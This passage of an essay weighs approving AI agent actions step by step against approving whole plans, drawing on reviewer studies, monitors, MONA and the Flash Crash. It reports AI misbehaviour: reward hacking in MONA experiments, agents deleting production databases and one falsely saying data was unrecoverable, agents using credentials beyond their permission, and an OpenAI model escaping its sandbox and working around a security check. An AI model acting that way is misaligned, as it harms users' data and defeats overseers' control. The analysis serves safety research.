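4. So even if a reviewer judges every step correctly, the plan may be unsafe.

The first premise is hard to deny. The electrical cabinet is an example, and Spera's two capabilities prove that such cases exist. The second premise is weaker because "that step's own effect" is ambiguous. A step's effect depends on the state it starts from. The reviewer could judge it from the state before the plan began, from the state the approved steps have produced so far, or with the whole plan in view. The argument is strongest against a reviewer who judges every step from the state before the plan began.

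### Four servers

Suppose a website runs on four servers, A, B, C and D, and needs at least two running to stay up. An agent wants to update A, B and C. Each update takes one server offline for an hour, and the three hours overlap. The agent asks permission for each update separately.

| Request | Servers left, judged from the starting state | Servers left, counting the updates already approved |
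|---|---|---|
| Take A offline | 3 | 3 |
| Take B offline | 3 | 2 |
| Take C offline | 3 | 1 |

A reviewer who judges every request from the starting state finds three servers left each time and approves all three updates, so the website goes down. A reviewer who updates the count after each approval refuses to take C offline. The second reviewer also approves one step at a time and has seen no more of the plan than the first.

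This works for more than servers. Suppose the system starts in a safe state, and the reviewer allows only steps that lead from the current state to another safe state. Then the system is safe after the first step, and therefore after the second, and so on to the end of the plan. Step approval can therefore rule out a hazard completely if the reviewer knows the true current state, knows what each step will do, and counts the effects of steps still under way.

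In another version of the plan, the agent takes A and B offline and then asks to switch off a power feed so that an electrician can work on it. The reviewer's record lists C and D as running, and two servers are enough, so the reviewer approves. But the reviewer doesn't know that the feed powers C and D. Once the feed is off, the record still lists two servers as running, but none are.

The reviewer here needs a better model of the building. In STAMP's terms, the process model is wrong, as it was at Moerdijk, where everyone believed that the catalyst could not react. Updating the count doesn't help, because the reviewer updates it correctly for A and B and has no reason to change it for the feed. Seeing all three steps together wouldn't help either, since the list doesn't show which feed supplies which server.

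Feedback might have corrected the model if the steps had come in a different order. If the agent had switched off the feed first, C and D would have gone down while A and B kept the website up. Anyone who then checked the servers would have found two running instead of four and refused to take A offline. Because the agent switched off the feed last, the reviewer learned about the wiring from the outage.

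### How steps interact

Steps in a plan can interact in at least five ways, and each requires the reviewer to keep track of something different.

| Kind of interaction | Example | What the reviewer has to track |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Three updates take servers offline at the same time | What is in use now |
| Accumulation | Twenty purchases of $40 each stay under a $50 limit but come to $800 | The running total |
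| An earlier step undoes a later one's assumption | The agent deletes the photographs on the laptop, and then cancels the cloud storage | Which facts each approval relies on, and whether they are still true |
| Joint capability | The agent reads customer records, and then gets permission to post on a public website | Everything the agent has read and everything it can do |
| Order | The agent deletes an old database before copying it to the new one | What has happened, and what has to happen next |

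The kinds overlap, and one accident can involve several. Shared resources and accumulation are easy to confuse, but they differ in whether spacing out the steps helps. If the agent updates the servers on three different days, the problem disappears because each server is back up before the next goes down. Spreading the purchases over three days still spends the same amount of money.

Keeping a running record of state takes much less work than comparing the steps with one another. A plan of 50 steps has 1,225 pairs of steps to compare, but a reviewer with a running record needs only 50 checks. Like the drug regulators' list of enzymes, though, the record covers only what somebody thought to put in it. A record of servers won't show that an agent has read customer data.

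### Does a record help in practice?

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied a problem caused by the joint effects of several steps. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so nothing in the request looks wrong. The agent copies the rows because an attacker hid instructions in a supplier's note, but an agent that copied them by mistake would make the same request.

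They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Two thirds of the unsafe requests could be recognised only from earlier steps. The volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
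| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers with more information approved fewer unsafe requests, but those who had the full log still approved almost a third of them. Telling reviewers the combined effect may have helped further, though with 20 people in each group the difference from the log could be chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the log group and the combined-effect group each approved 7 out of 30. Real reviewers would probably see violations in far fewer than half of requests, and might pay less attention.

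Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor, a program that records what the agent has done and which files came from which. It found 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when they removed its accumulated record. It found 51 when part of the record of the agent's actions was missing, so its success depends on capturing everything the agent does.

### Judging a step in the light of the plan

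The argument against step approval fails when the reviewer judges each step with the rest of the plan in mind. A reviewer who knows that the agent intends to update A, B and C can ask it to stagger the updates before any server goes offline. A reviewer who only counts the servers offline finds the problem when two are already down and one more fault would cause an outage.

A reviewer sometimes has to look ahead, because refusing a step can be the dangerous choice. With the batch reactor, a reviewer who allowed the catalyst and then hesitated over the water would have let the reactor overheat. By then, neither keeping count nor careful reading could undo the earlier approval, so the reviewer needs to ask about the cooling before allowing the catalyst. A guarantee that no single step leads to a hazard assumes that waiting is always safe.

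Anthropic's automatic reviewer falls between isolated approval and whole-plan approval. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands so far, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer evaluates the script's contents. But Anthropic withholds the results of those commands, mainly because an attacker could hide instructions in them. For example, if the agent ran a command to count the running servers, the reviewer would receive the command but not the count. Anthropic has since made an exception for commands that could discard unsaved changes to code, and now shows the reviewer the current state of the files first.

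A reviewer can also misread the record of a session. In a test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the automatic reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but mistaken something earlier in the session for consent, such as the user's approval of a similar action.

Seeing the plan helps only if the agent keeps to it. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that when a reviewer refuses an action, agents look for another way to reach the same goal. The new route may interact with the earlier steps in ways the reviewer hasn't considered. Other people also change the system. If a colleague takes server D offline at noon, a plan approved that morning is no longer safe. Step approval helps here, because a reviewer who checks just before each action can notice the change and stop the plan before it does harm.

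People seem to read plans more critically than single requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But a user may reject a plan because it would produce ugly code, so we can't tell how many of those rejections were about safety.

### Rewarding steps during training

People also approve steps when they train models. In *reinforcement learning*, developers adjust a model so that its behaviour earns more of a numerical reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes an *outcome reward*, which depends on the final answer, from a *process reward*, which scores the steps along the way. Process rewards can work well. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes a data-analysis model that scored 78.73% and 64.84% on two tests after training that included process rewards,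 and beat a version trained on outcomes alone.

Much of this work began with mathematical reasoning, where checking steps is unusually reliable. If every line of a proof follows from the lines before it, the conclusion holds, because adding a line can't make an earlier one false. Mistakes in single steps are still a problem. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calculates that if each step is valid with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a chain of 100 steps is entirely valid with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, even though 99 of its steps are valid on average. A perfect step checker would be enough for a proof but not for the servers, because taking C offline changes whether it is safe for A to be offline.

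Rewarding good steps can also produce a worse result. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that an agent that maximises its total process reward will get the best final outcome only if the same actions are best for both the process reward and the outcome. If a step that earns more approval leads to a worse outcome, training will push the agent towards that step.

### MONA

An agent trained on outcomes may discover a series of steps that earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method for preventing multi-step reward hacking. The paper defines this as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps were "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the high reward. Spera's forbidden outcome has the same structure, since it needs both capabilities.

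Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA value a step differently:

ordinary value of a step = its immediate reward + the expected rewards from all later steps

MONA value of a step = its immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, made without seeing what the agent goes on to do. The agent can therefore still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

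One of the MONA experiments uses a small grid where an agent has to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and each move loses 0.01. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with a box and then score twice. Blocking the camera earns nothing immediately, but ordinary training gives that step credit for the extra point that comes later. MONA rewards that step only through the overseer's approval, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole has no reason to approve of blocking the camera.

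In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, and the second on whether the program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, according to tests it had not written. The overseer used the same reward rules in both cases and didn't have to notice the cheating.

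MONA does not prevent a harmful step that earns a high reward by itself. It also stops working if approval depends on the outcome of the step. Farquhar and colleagues had a model summarise loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, which predicted the right decision. When they based approval on the decision that a second, fixed model made from the summary, the first model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary.

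Building a good overseer is also hard. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the published data for the camera game, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and MONA with a perfect overseer led to none. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with ones that had learned from examples, the best version still produced no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. These were short training runs, so longer ones might close the gap. Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, since agents won't learn excellent strategies that their overseers can't understand. They don't recommend it for current systems.

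MONA is the best case for step approval. An agent trained on outcomes may find harmful combinations of steps because they earn reward, and a reviewer can't be sure of recognising them. MONA's training gives the agent no reason to set them up. But nobody set up the outage in the server example. An overseer who thought each update was useful and forgot to count the servers would reward all three, and MONA would teach the agent to ask for them.

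Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to shrink steps until an overseer can evaluate each one accurately, so that the agent can't hide a bad strategy inside one. But smaller steps can make accidental interactions harder to spot. If an agent asks to "update A, B and C this afternoon", a reviewer could see that the request would take three of a service's four servers offline. If the agent makes three separate requests, no single request contains that information.

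## What has been seen in AI agents so far?

The outage in the server example is imaginary, but since 2025 several companies have lost databases to AI agents, and researchers have recorded harm that no single action explains. Not all of these cases support the argument against checking parts separately. If an agent breaks its instructions, a better check of that agent might have caught the fault. The cases that support the argument are those where the agents did what people asked and the harm came from the combination of their actions.

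### Groups that behave unlike their members

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the clearest experiment on a group, described in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025. They had 24 copies of a language model play a game in randomly chosen pairs. Each agent in a pair picked a letter from the same list of ten, and both gained points if the letters matched or lost points if they didn't. An agent could see its last five games but wasn't told that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models they tried, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

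Any letter would have served equally well, but some won much more often than others. In two of the models, individual agents already preferred those letters, which may explain the result. The other two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, showed no detectable preference on their first move, but their groups still favoured particular letters.

Ashery and colleagues looked for the cause in games with only two letters. Agents almost always kept their letter after matching a partner and almost always switched after failing to match. A preference for one letter appeared by the third move. In one example, an agent and its partners had failed to match twice, with the letters M and Q swapped the second time. Agents running one of the models chose M 85% of the time after one such history, but chose Q only 45% of the time after the same history with M and Q exchanged. This preference made one letter succeed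 slightly more often, and each success led agents to repeat it.

So the agents were unbiased only on their first move. A tester who gave a single agent the right two-game history would have found the asymmetry, but it is hard to know which histories to try. With ten letters and a memory of five games, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, possible histories.

Every agent followed the rules of the game, so each part worked, but together they produced something nobody designed. The experiment shows that this effect exists, but it doesn't show that the effect has caused a loss. Nothing was at stake, and the models are now old.

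Combining the standards that connect agents to tools and to one another can also create security weaknesses. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) built formal models of five such combinations and found 20 violations of security properties. Their main example is a weakness that can't be found by analysing either standard alone. It requires an attacker to plant instructions for the agent, and they found it in a model, not in records of what agents had done.

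### Judging actions and judging sequences

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer records, reads some emails, saves a working file and sends an email that contains raw customer data. No attacker is involved, and each step is a normal part of the job.

One study ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 357 times across 40 simulated tasks and compared several monitors on 72 of those runs. Under the study's rules, 38 of the 72 ended in a violation.

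| Monitor | Violating runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flags certain tools by keyword | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| A language model judges each action alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| The same model also sees the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Keeps a running record of the whole sequence | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The last monitor, which is their own, records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It then uses earlier runs of the same type of task to estimate how likely a violation is within the next few steps. On average, it raised the alarm 3.7 steps in advance.

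This is weaker evidence for keeping a record than it looks, because the test favours the monitor. The rules that decided which runs were violations are the same ones the monitor uses to track risk. Under these rules, a run is a violation if the agent read sensitive data and then did something irreversible over the network, whatever the message contained. If an agent removed all the customers' details before sending its email, a judge that correctly let it through would have been marked as missing a violation.

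Knowing only the type of task also gives nearly the same result. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, compared with 6 of the other 157. Flagging every communication or data-handling run, without watching the agent, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%).

Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation. This follows from their model's assumption that a run always has some chance of entering the "violated" state and can never leave it. An accident is likewise certain in the long run at any nuclear plant with a fixed annual risk.

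The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built is better evidence because it checks the agent's actions against the user's own instructions. Adding the accumulated record it depends on raised the number of legitimate actions it wrongly flagged only from 3 to 5 out of 120. Without the user's instructions, it found fewer than half as many multi-step violations and wrongly flagged 15 legitimate actions. When the monitor could block actions, two small models carried out forbidden actions in 13 of 240 runs under attack, compared with 110 when nothing stopped them. They completed 206 of 240 legitimate tasks with blocking and 214 without it. Because attacks caused these violations, they are not cases in which every part worked as intended.

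Monitoring individual actions and judging complete runs are both difficult. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a model trained to check each action, along with its context, before the agent carries it out. The paper's error analysis lists 47 cases where risk spread over several steps, and the same number involving misunderstood or malicious tools. According to *DriftNet* (2026), even leading models reach an F1 score of only 76.7% on one benchmark for judging whether a finished run was safe. F1 combines the share of unsafe runs a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

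A verdict on a finished run also comes too late to prevent the harm. *PASTABench* (2026) therefore tests when a monitor reacts. Each of its 1,139 recorded runs is labeled with the first visible sign of risk and the point after which continuing would cause irreversible harm. A monitor that warns after that point may be accurate but is of little use.

### Deleted databases

In February 2026, the online learning community DataTalks.Club lost its live production database. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, had been using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform records what it manages in a *state file*.

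Several reasonable decisions together led to data loss. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev explains that he reused his first project's network for a second project to save money. He was also working on a new laptop, and Fortune (2026) reports that a small mistake in setting it up caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent then obtained the state file and used Terraform to destroy what the file described, in order to set things up properly. The file also described the DataTalks.Club website, so Terraform deleted two and a half years of records along with the snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups.

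The agent was trying to clean up, and Terraform carried out its commands correctly. In STAMP's terms, the agent's process model was wrong about what the file covered. Apart from the set-up mistake, this is close to what Leveson calls a component interaction accident.

Whole-plan approval only helps if someone reads the plan. Terraform has this kind of approval built in, with one command that lists every change it would make and another that makes the changes. In the comments under dsr12's *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026), a post on a technology forum, a reader quotes Grigorev as saying that he let the agent run both commands without reading the plan himself.

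The agents in two other well-known cases were clearly not doing what people wanted. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) summarise both in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. It then falsely told the owner that the data could not be restored. In April 2026, an agent working for the software company PocketOS ran into a credentials problem while working on a test system. It found a different access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the production database.

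Even in the PocketOS case, the agent's overreach was one of several causes. The token allowed far more than it needed to, the company kept backups on the same storage as the database, and the hosting provider's system carried out the deletion immediately. The provider has since added a delay. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes what appears to be the same incident and reports that the deletion took nine seconds, which left little time for a person to step in. It also says the backups could not be recovered, whereas Kaya and colleagues report that the provider restored the data from its own backups. Both can be true if the unrecoverable backups were the company's.

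The same combination of permissions led to a near miss in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), which describes three developers who had turned off approval for individual commands because the requests interrupted their work. Their computers also held credentials for production databases. Two of their agents each deleted a table from a production system, but both tables turned out to be temporary ones that the developers had meant to rebuild. As with the electrical cabinet, turning off approvals and storing production credentials are each less dangerous without the other. The account is anonymous and doesn't show how common such arrangements are.

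### Ordinary requests with hidden dangers

Kaya and colleagues, who develop a database tool, also tested what happens when agents make mistakes. Over 9,468 runs, they gave six small models everyday requests on nine database systems without mentioning the dangers they had built in.

One request was to tidy up the production data by deleting everything except five named sets. A backup copy of the customers' orders was not among the five, so agents deleted it. Other agents deleted it when asked to free up disk space. Of the 392 runs that ended in permanent loss, 215 lost only this backup. An agent that followed the tidying request exactly would delete the backup. This does no immediate harm because the original orders survive, but losing a backup was also the first half of the accident with the laptop photographs.

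Another danger came from the interface of one system, where a single command empties whichever database the agent is connected to. Every connection starts in the same database, and the researchers had put the production data there. In 23 of the 57 runs with losses on that system, the agent meant to empty the test data and emptied production instead. A reviewer who saw only the command could not have told which database it would empty. A different layout would have avoided these losses.

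Agents also gave poor accounts of what they had done. In at least 20% of the runs that caused damage, the agent left no usable report, mostly because it ran out of turns first. Anyone relying on the agent's reports to approve the next step would have an outdated picture of the system.

In 24 of 4,032 runs with restricted permissions, an agent went further than its task required and used an administrator's password that the researchers had left in the database, usually after the system had refused a request. As in the PocketOS case, the agent exceeded its authority.

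Two larger collections of incidents show how varied the causes are, but not how often parts that each work cause harm in combination. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorts 199 incidents by root cause. Untrusted instructions, such as text planted by an attacker, caused 82. Agents going beyond their task caused 27, and actions on the wrong target caused 25, including the DataTalks.Club deletion. Only 72 incidents did harm in the wild, and 89 were demonstrations by researchers. Like HSE's review of control systems, the catalogue gives each incident one root cause, so it can't show how many incidents needed several causes together.

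*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) rates 326 of 547 incidents with coding assistants as high or critical in severity. People are more likely to report serious mistakes, so this doesn't show that most mistakes by coding agents are serious.

### Why OpenAI began to monitor whole sequences

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model the company built to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

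In one case, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but under the rules of the public benchmark it was working on, participants were to submit their results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model got out of its sandbox and submitted them there. Like the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen, it had conflicting instructions from two sources, but it also broke through a barrier that should have held.

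In another case, the model worked around a security check through steps that could each look acceptable alone. According to its recorded reasoning, this was the purpose. OpenAI concluded that a monitor should also assess "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" The company suspended the model and built a monitor that reviews everything the model has done so far in a session. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue. OpenAI also found that the model got worse at remembering its instructions during long sessions, and trained it to do better.

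To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It published no detection or false-alarm rates. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran, so its low severity may be partly due to luck.

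This monitor looks for a model that is working around a restriction. An agent that takes three servers offline for routine updates isn't working around anything, so the monitor may have nothing to detect. Someone would still have to tell the monitor that two servers must stay up.

In the same month, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August by the research organisation METR. Containment failed, but the incident also involved interaction among agents, who together achieved things that the investigators thought no single agent was likely to manage.

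### Is safety a property of the model?

Before any of these incidents, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about AI safety have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. Their main example is a phishing email, which can look exactly like an ordinary one. The harmful part is the web page it links to, and the model that writes the email has no access to that page.

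They were writing mainly about misuse, where a person wants to do harm. They thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents, and noted that others had already argued for looking at the whole system in those cases. The database incidents suggest that the argument applies to accidents quite well. Whether deleting a table is safe depends on which table it is and whether a copy exists, and the model may know neither.

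A reply that May, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepted much of this but objected to the blanket claim. It argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. By contrast, the blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* attributes safety entirely to the system. Its example is a program that can only answer "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", which is harmless however intelligent the model inside it is. That is true, but people give agents access to databases because they want them to do more than choose between two fixed answers.

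Kaya and colleagues varied both the model and the database, so their experiment lets us compare the two influences. With the databases' standard settings, the share of runs with permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% depending on the model, and from 0 to 15% depending on the database. The database with no permanent losses automatically takes a snapshot before deleting a table. A planned test found that attempted damage varied more between databases than between models. But the measure missed some kinds of change, and when the researchers included them, the result for the dangerous tasks was inconclusive.

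These results fit the reply better than the blanket claim. In this experiment, choosing a more forgiving database mattered about as much as choosing a better model. The models were all small, and some of the gap between databases came from how the researchers set them up, so the balance could differ for the strongest agents.

### Has anyone compared step approval with whole-plan approval?

We know of no controlled comparison between approving AI plans step by step and approving them as a whole. A direct test would use plans whose steps are dangerous only in combination. One group of reviewers would review each step as it came up, another would review the whole plan beforehand, and the researchers would count the dangerous plans each group approved.

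Several experiments come close to comparing approval of single steps with approval of whole plans. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues saw different amounts of history, but all of them decided on a single pending action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people supervised a simulated agent by approving each action, leaving each action to an automatic reviewer, or setting rules in advance for categories such as spending money and deleting things.

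The standing rules did worst, blocking 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action did. People chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them one at a time. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. This is evidence that deciding in advance doesn't help if people put off the decision, but the rules covered categories of action, so the result may not apply to approving whole plans.

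In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), sixteen people used both an ordinary spreadsheet agent and one that let them inspect and change each action. With the second, they noticed errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. However, the study compared step-by-step control with review after the work, not with approval of a plan beforehand.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving every action is already showing strain, and it lists reviewing plans before execution among the ways to improve on it. That is a reasonable suggestion, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of one command. A plan that includes "empty the test database" looks fine even if the command will empty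 the production database. A fair comparison of the two methods would therefore need two kinds of dangerous plan, some whose steps clash and some with a single wrong detail.

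## Can a system model cover a plan that acts on the open world?

To judge a whole plan, someone needs a *system model*, a description of the things the plan acts on and how they respond. Engineers who analyse an aircraft's brakes can write a fairly good one. They have a list of the parts, because their company built or bought them, and they can choose a boundary, such as the aircraft and its crew. One manufacturer is responsible for the design, and nobody may change the parts without approval.

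A plan to sell shares, reorganise a hospital or drain a marsh has few of these advantages. Nobody has a list of everyone who trades in a market, and traders come and go all day. Nobody designed the market as a whole, so there is no one to ask what each part is for. Unlike an aircraft's wheels, the parts also react to the plan. A trader who notices a large sale may change what she does.

The difference is one of degree. The engineers at Moerdijk could list every vessel in their plant and were still wrong about the catalyst.

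### Where to draw the boundary

Leveson's rule is to include in the system whatever its designers have some control over, which is why the nuclear plant's release was inside the system and the wind was outside it. She also says that a hazard should not be a state that the system must be in to do its job. Air traffic control can't do its job without aircraft in the air, so although any two of them could collide, the hazard is two aircraft closer together than the minimum distance.

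Someone else may be able to control what one designer can't. Over the years, people may move closer to a chemical plant because they work there or because the land is cheap. The local government can control that through zoning, so the plant's designers are responsible for controlling chemical releases and the government for controlling nearby housing. Leveson doesn't think separate lists of responsibilities are enough. She wants someone to analyse the larger system first and then give each designer a share of the work.

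The rule strains when nobody controls the larger system. Regulators write some of a market's rules, but they don't tell people what to buy.

It is also hard to separate a system from its environment when a plan influences things its designer doesn't control. A fund can't give orders to other traders, so strictly they belong to its environment, but a large sale changes what they do. Leveson defines a hazard by what would happen in the worst environmental conditions. For a chemical plant, those are easy to imagine, such as a wind blowing towards a crowded town. For a seller, the worst case is that every buyer leaves, which makes almost any sale dangerous. To learn anything more useful, the fund has to estimate how buyers will respond, which means including them in the model.

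One of Leveson's examples suggests a better boundary. The people who defined the losses for a proposed mission to the outer planets included harm to other missions. Their spacecraft might, for example, use too much of the Deep Space Network, the antennas that many missions share. They controlled how much of the network they used, even though they didn't control the other missions. A model of a plan should therefore include whatever the plan uses up or changes, even if someone else controls it.

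### Three problems in describing an action

AI researchers faced a similar difficulty when they began writing programs that could plan. Such a program needs a description of every action it might take, and three things proved hard to describe.

The *frame problem* is the problem of listing what an action leaves unchanged. A program can't deduce from logic alone that cancelling a subscription leaves the user's emails in place. For 100 actions and 1,000 facts, there could be nearly 100,000 such statements to write.

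The *ramification problem* is how to list an action's indirect effects. Switching off a power feed changes only the feed directly, but it can also take down a website, as in the server example.

The *qualification problem* is the difficulty of listing every precondition of an action. Restarting a server works only if it has power, its disk is intact, its network cable is plugged in, and so on, with no natural end to the list.

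Programmers usually get around these problems by having the program assume that nothing changes unless a rule implies a change, and that an action works unless its data include an obstacle. These defaults work well inside a machine whose engineers have kept its parts from affecting one another. In a market, they amount to assuming that everyone else will carry on as before.

### A sale that went as instructed

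On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the Flash Crash. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate futures and securities. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints its executive summary.

Prices had been falling since the morning because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so selling E-Minis protected the fund company against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program sold at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

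At that rate, the market had to trade about 833,000 contracts (75,000 / 0.09) before the program could finish. The sale took 20 minutes on 6 May. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of another large sale, using a mix of manual orders and programs that accounted for price and time as well as volume.

Many of the first buyers were probably *high-frequency traders*, firms whose computers trade very quickly and rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. The fund's program sold faster because volume had risen, and the price fell by about 3% in four minutes.

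The high-frequency traders then began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The value of waiting buy orders fell to less than 1% of its level that morning, and the price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

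The fund's program followed its instructions throughout, but its only measure of how much the market could absorb was volume, which also rises when traders resell the same contracts to one another. At nine per cent of volume, the 27,000 contracts traded in those 14 seconds allowed the program to sell about 2,400 more, although the high-frequency traders had added only 200 to their holdings.

A rule like this can even drive itself. Suppose that every contract the program sells leads other people to trade *m* contracts in the next minute. If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute, those sales alone will cause it to sell

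0.09 × *m* × *s*

in the next. If *m* is more than about 11, this is larger than *s*, and the program's sales keep growing even if nobody else has a new reason to trade. Real markets are less regular than this, but the calculation needs only the 9% rule, which the fund chose.

### Two kinds of pause

The trouble spread to individual shares because some traders were buying cheap E-Minis and selling the matching shares. Many of the firms that normally buy and sell shares all day had programs that stopped trading if prices moved too far. When these programs stopped, the firms had to work out whether the prices were real and how much they could lose. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Many offered to trade less, and a significant number withdrew completely.

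Orders to sell kept arriving, including automatic ones from ordinary investors. With so few buyers left, some of these orders matched placeholder offers of a penny, which firms had posted only to meet their duty to keep quoting a price. Some orders to buy went through at $100,000 a share. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled those trades after the market closed.

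The exchange's pause helped because E-Minis trade only there, so everyone stopped at once. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during those five seconds, which gave buyers time to come back. The firms' pauses did harm because they removed buyers while sellers carried on, though any one firm could have stopped without much effect on the market. The batch reactor's designers made a similar mistake when they assumed that holding everything still was safe.

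Leveson warns that safety standards can take years to change, but regulators responded quickly in this case. By 10 June, the SEC had approved a five-minute trading pause, across all American markets, for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

### How much did the sale matter?

According to Fortune (2016), the exchange itself contested the official explanation. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the five-second pause led to the rally. Bart Chilton, a member of the commission that regulates futures, also thought the cause was wider than one sale. He said there was "no one culprit" in *Crash Cart*, his statement on the findings (Chilton, 2010).

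Researchers have even disagreed about how the fund's program sold. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a market data company, thought the program never placed orders to sell immediately at the best price on offer. Two other researchers found that half of its orders were of that kind.

Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, also tried to mislead other traders by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. American authorities later said that his orders had contributed to the volatility. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that the orders "may have contributed" and that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

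Kirilenko and colleagues provide the best evidence that ordinary behaviour was enough to do much of the damage. They compared every E-Mini trade that day with those of the previous three days. The link between price changes and what high-frequency traders bought and sold was the same during the crash as before it, but slower firms that also bought and resold within the day behaved differently. Together the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund was selling 75,000. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors, and the official account drew on their early results, so their paper and the official account are not independent.

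The sale doesn't have to be the only cause for the crash to matter here. The fund's order did what its owner asked, and at least some of the harm came from how other people's programs reacted. Anyone who had tried to foresee this would have needed to know the following:

| What the model needed | What happened on 6 May | Could the fund have known? |
|---|---|---|
| The number of waiting buy orders | Their value had fallen by 55% since the morning | Largely, because the exchange publishes the orders closest to the current price |
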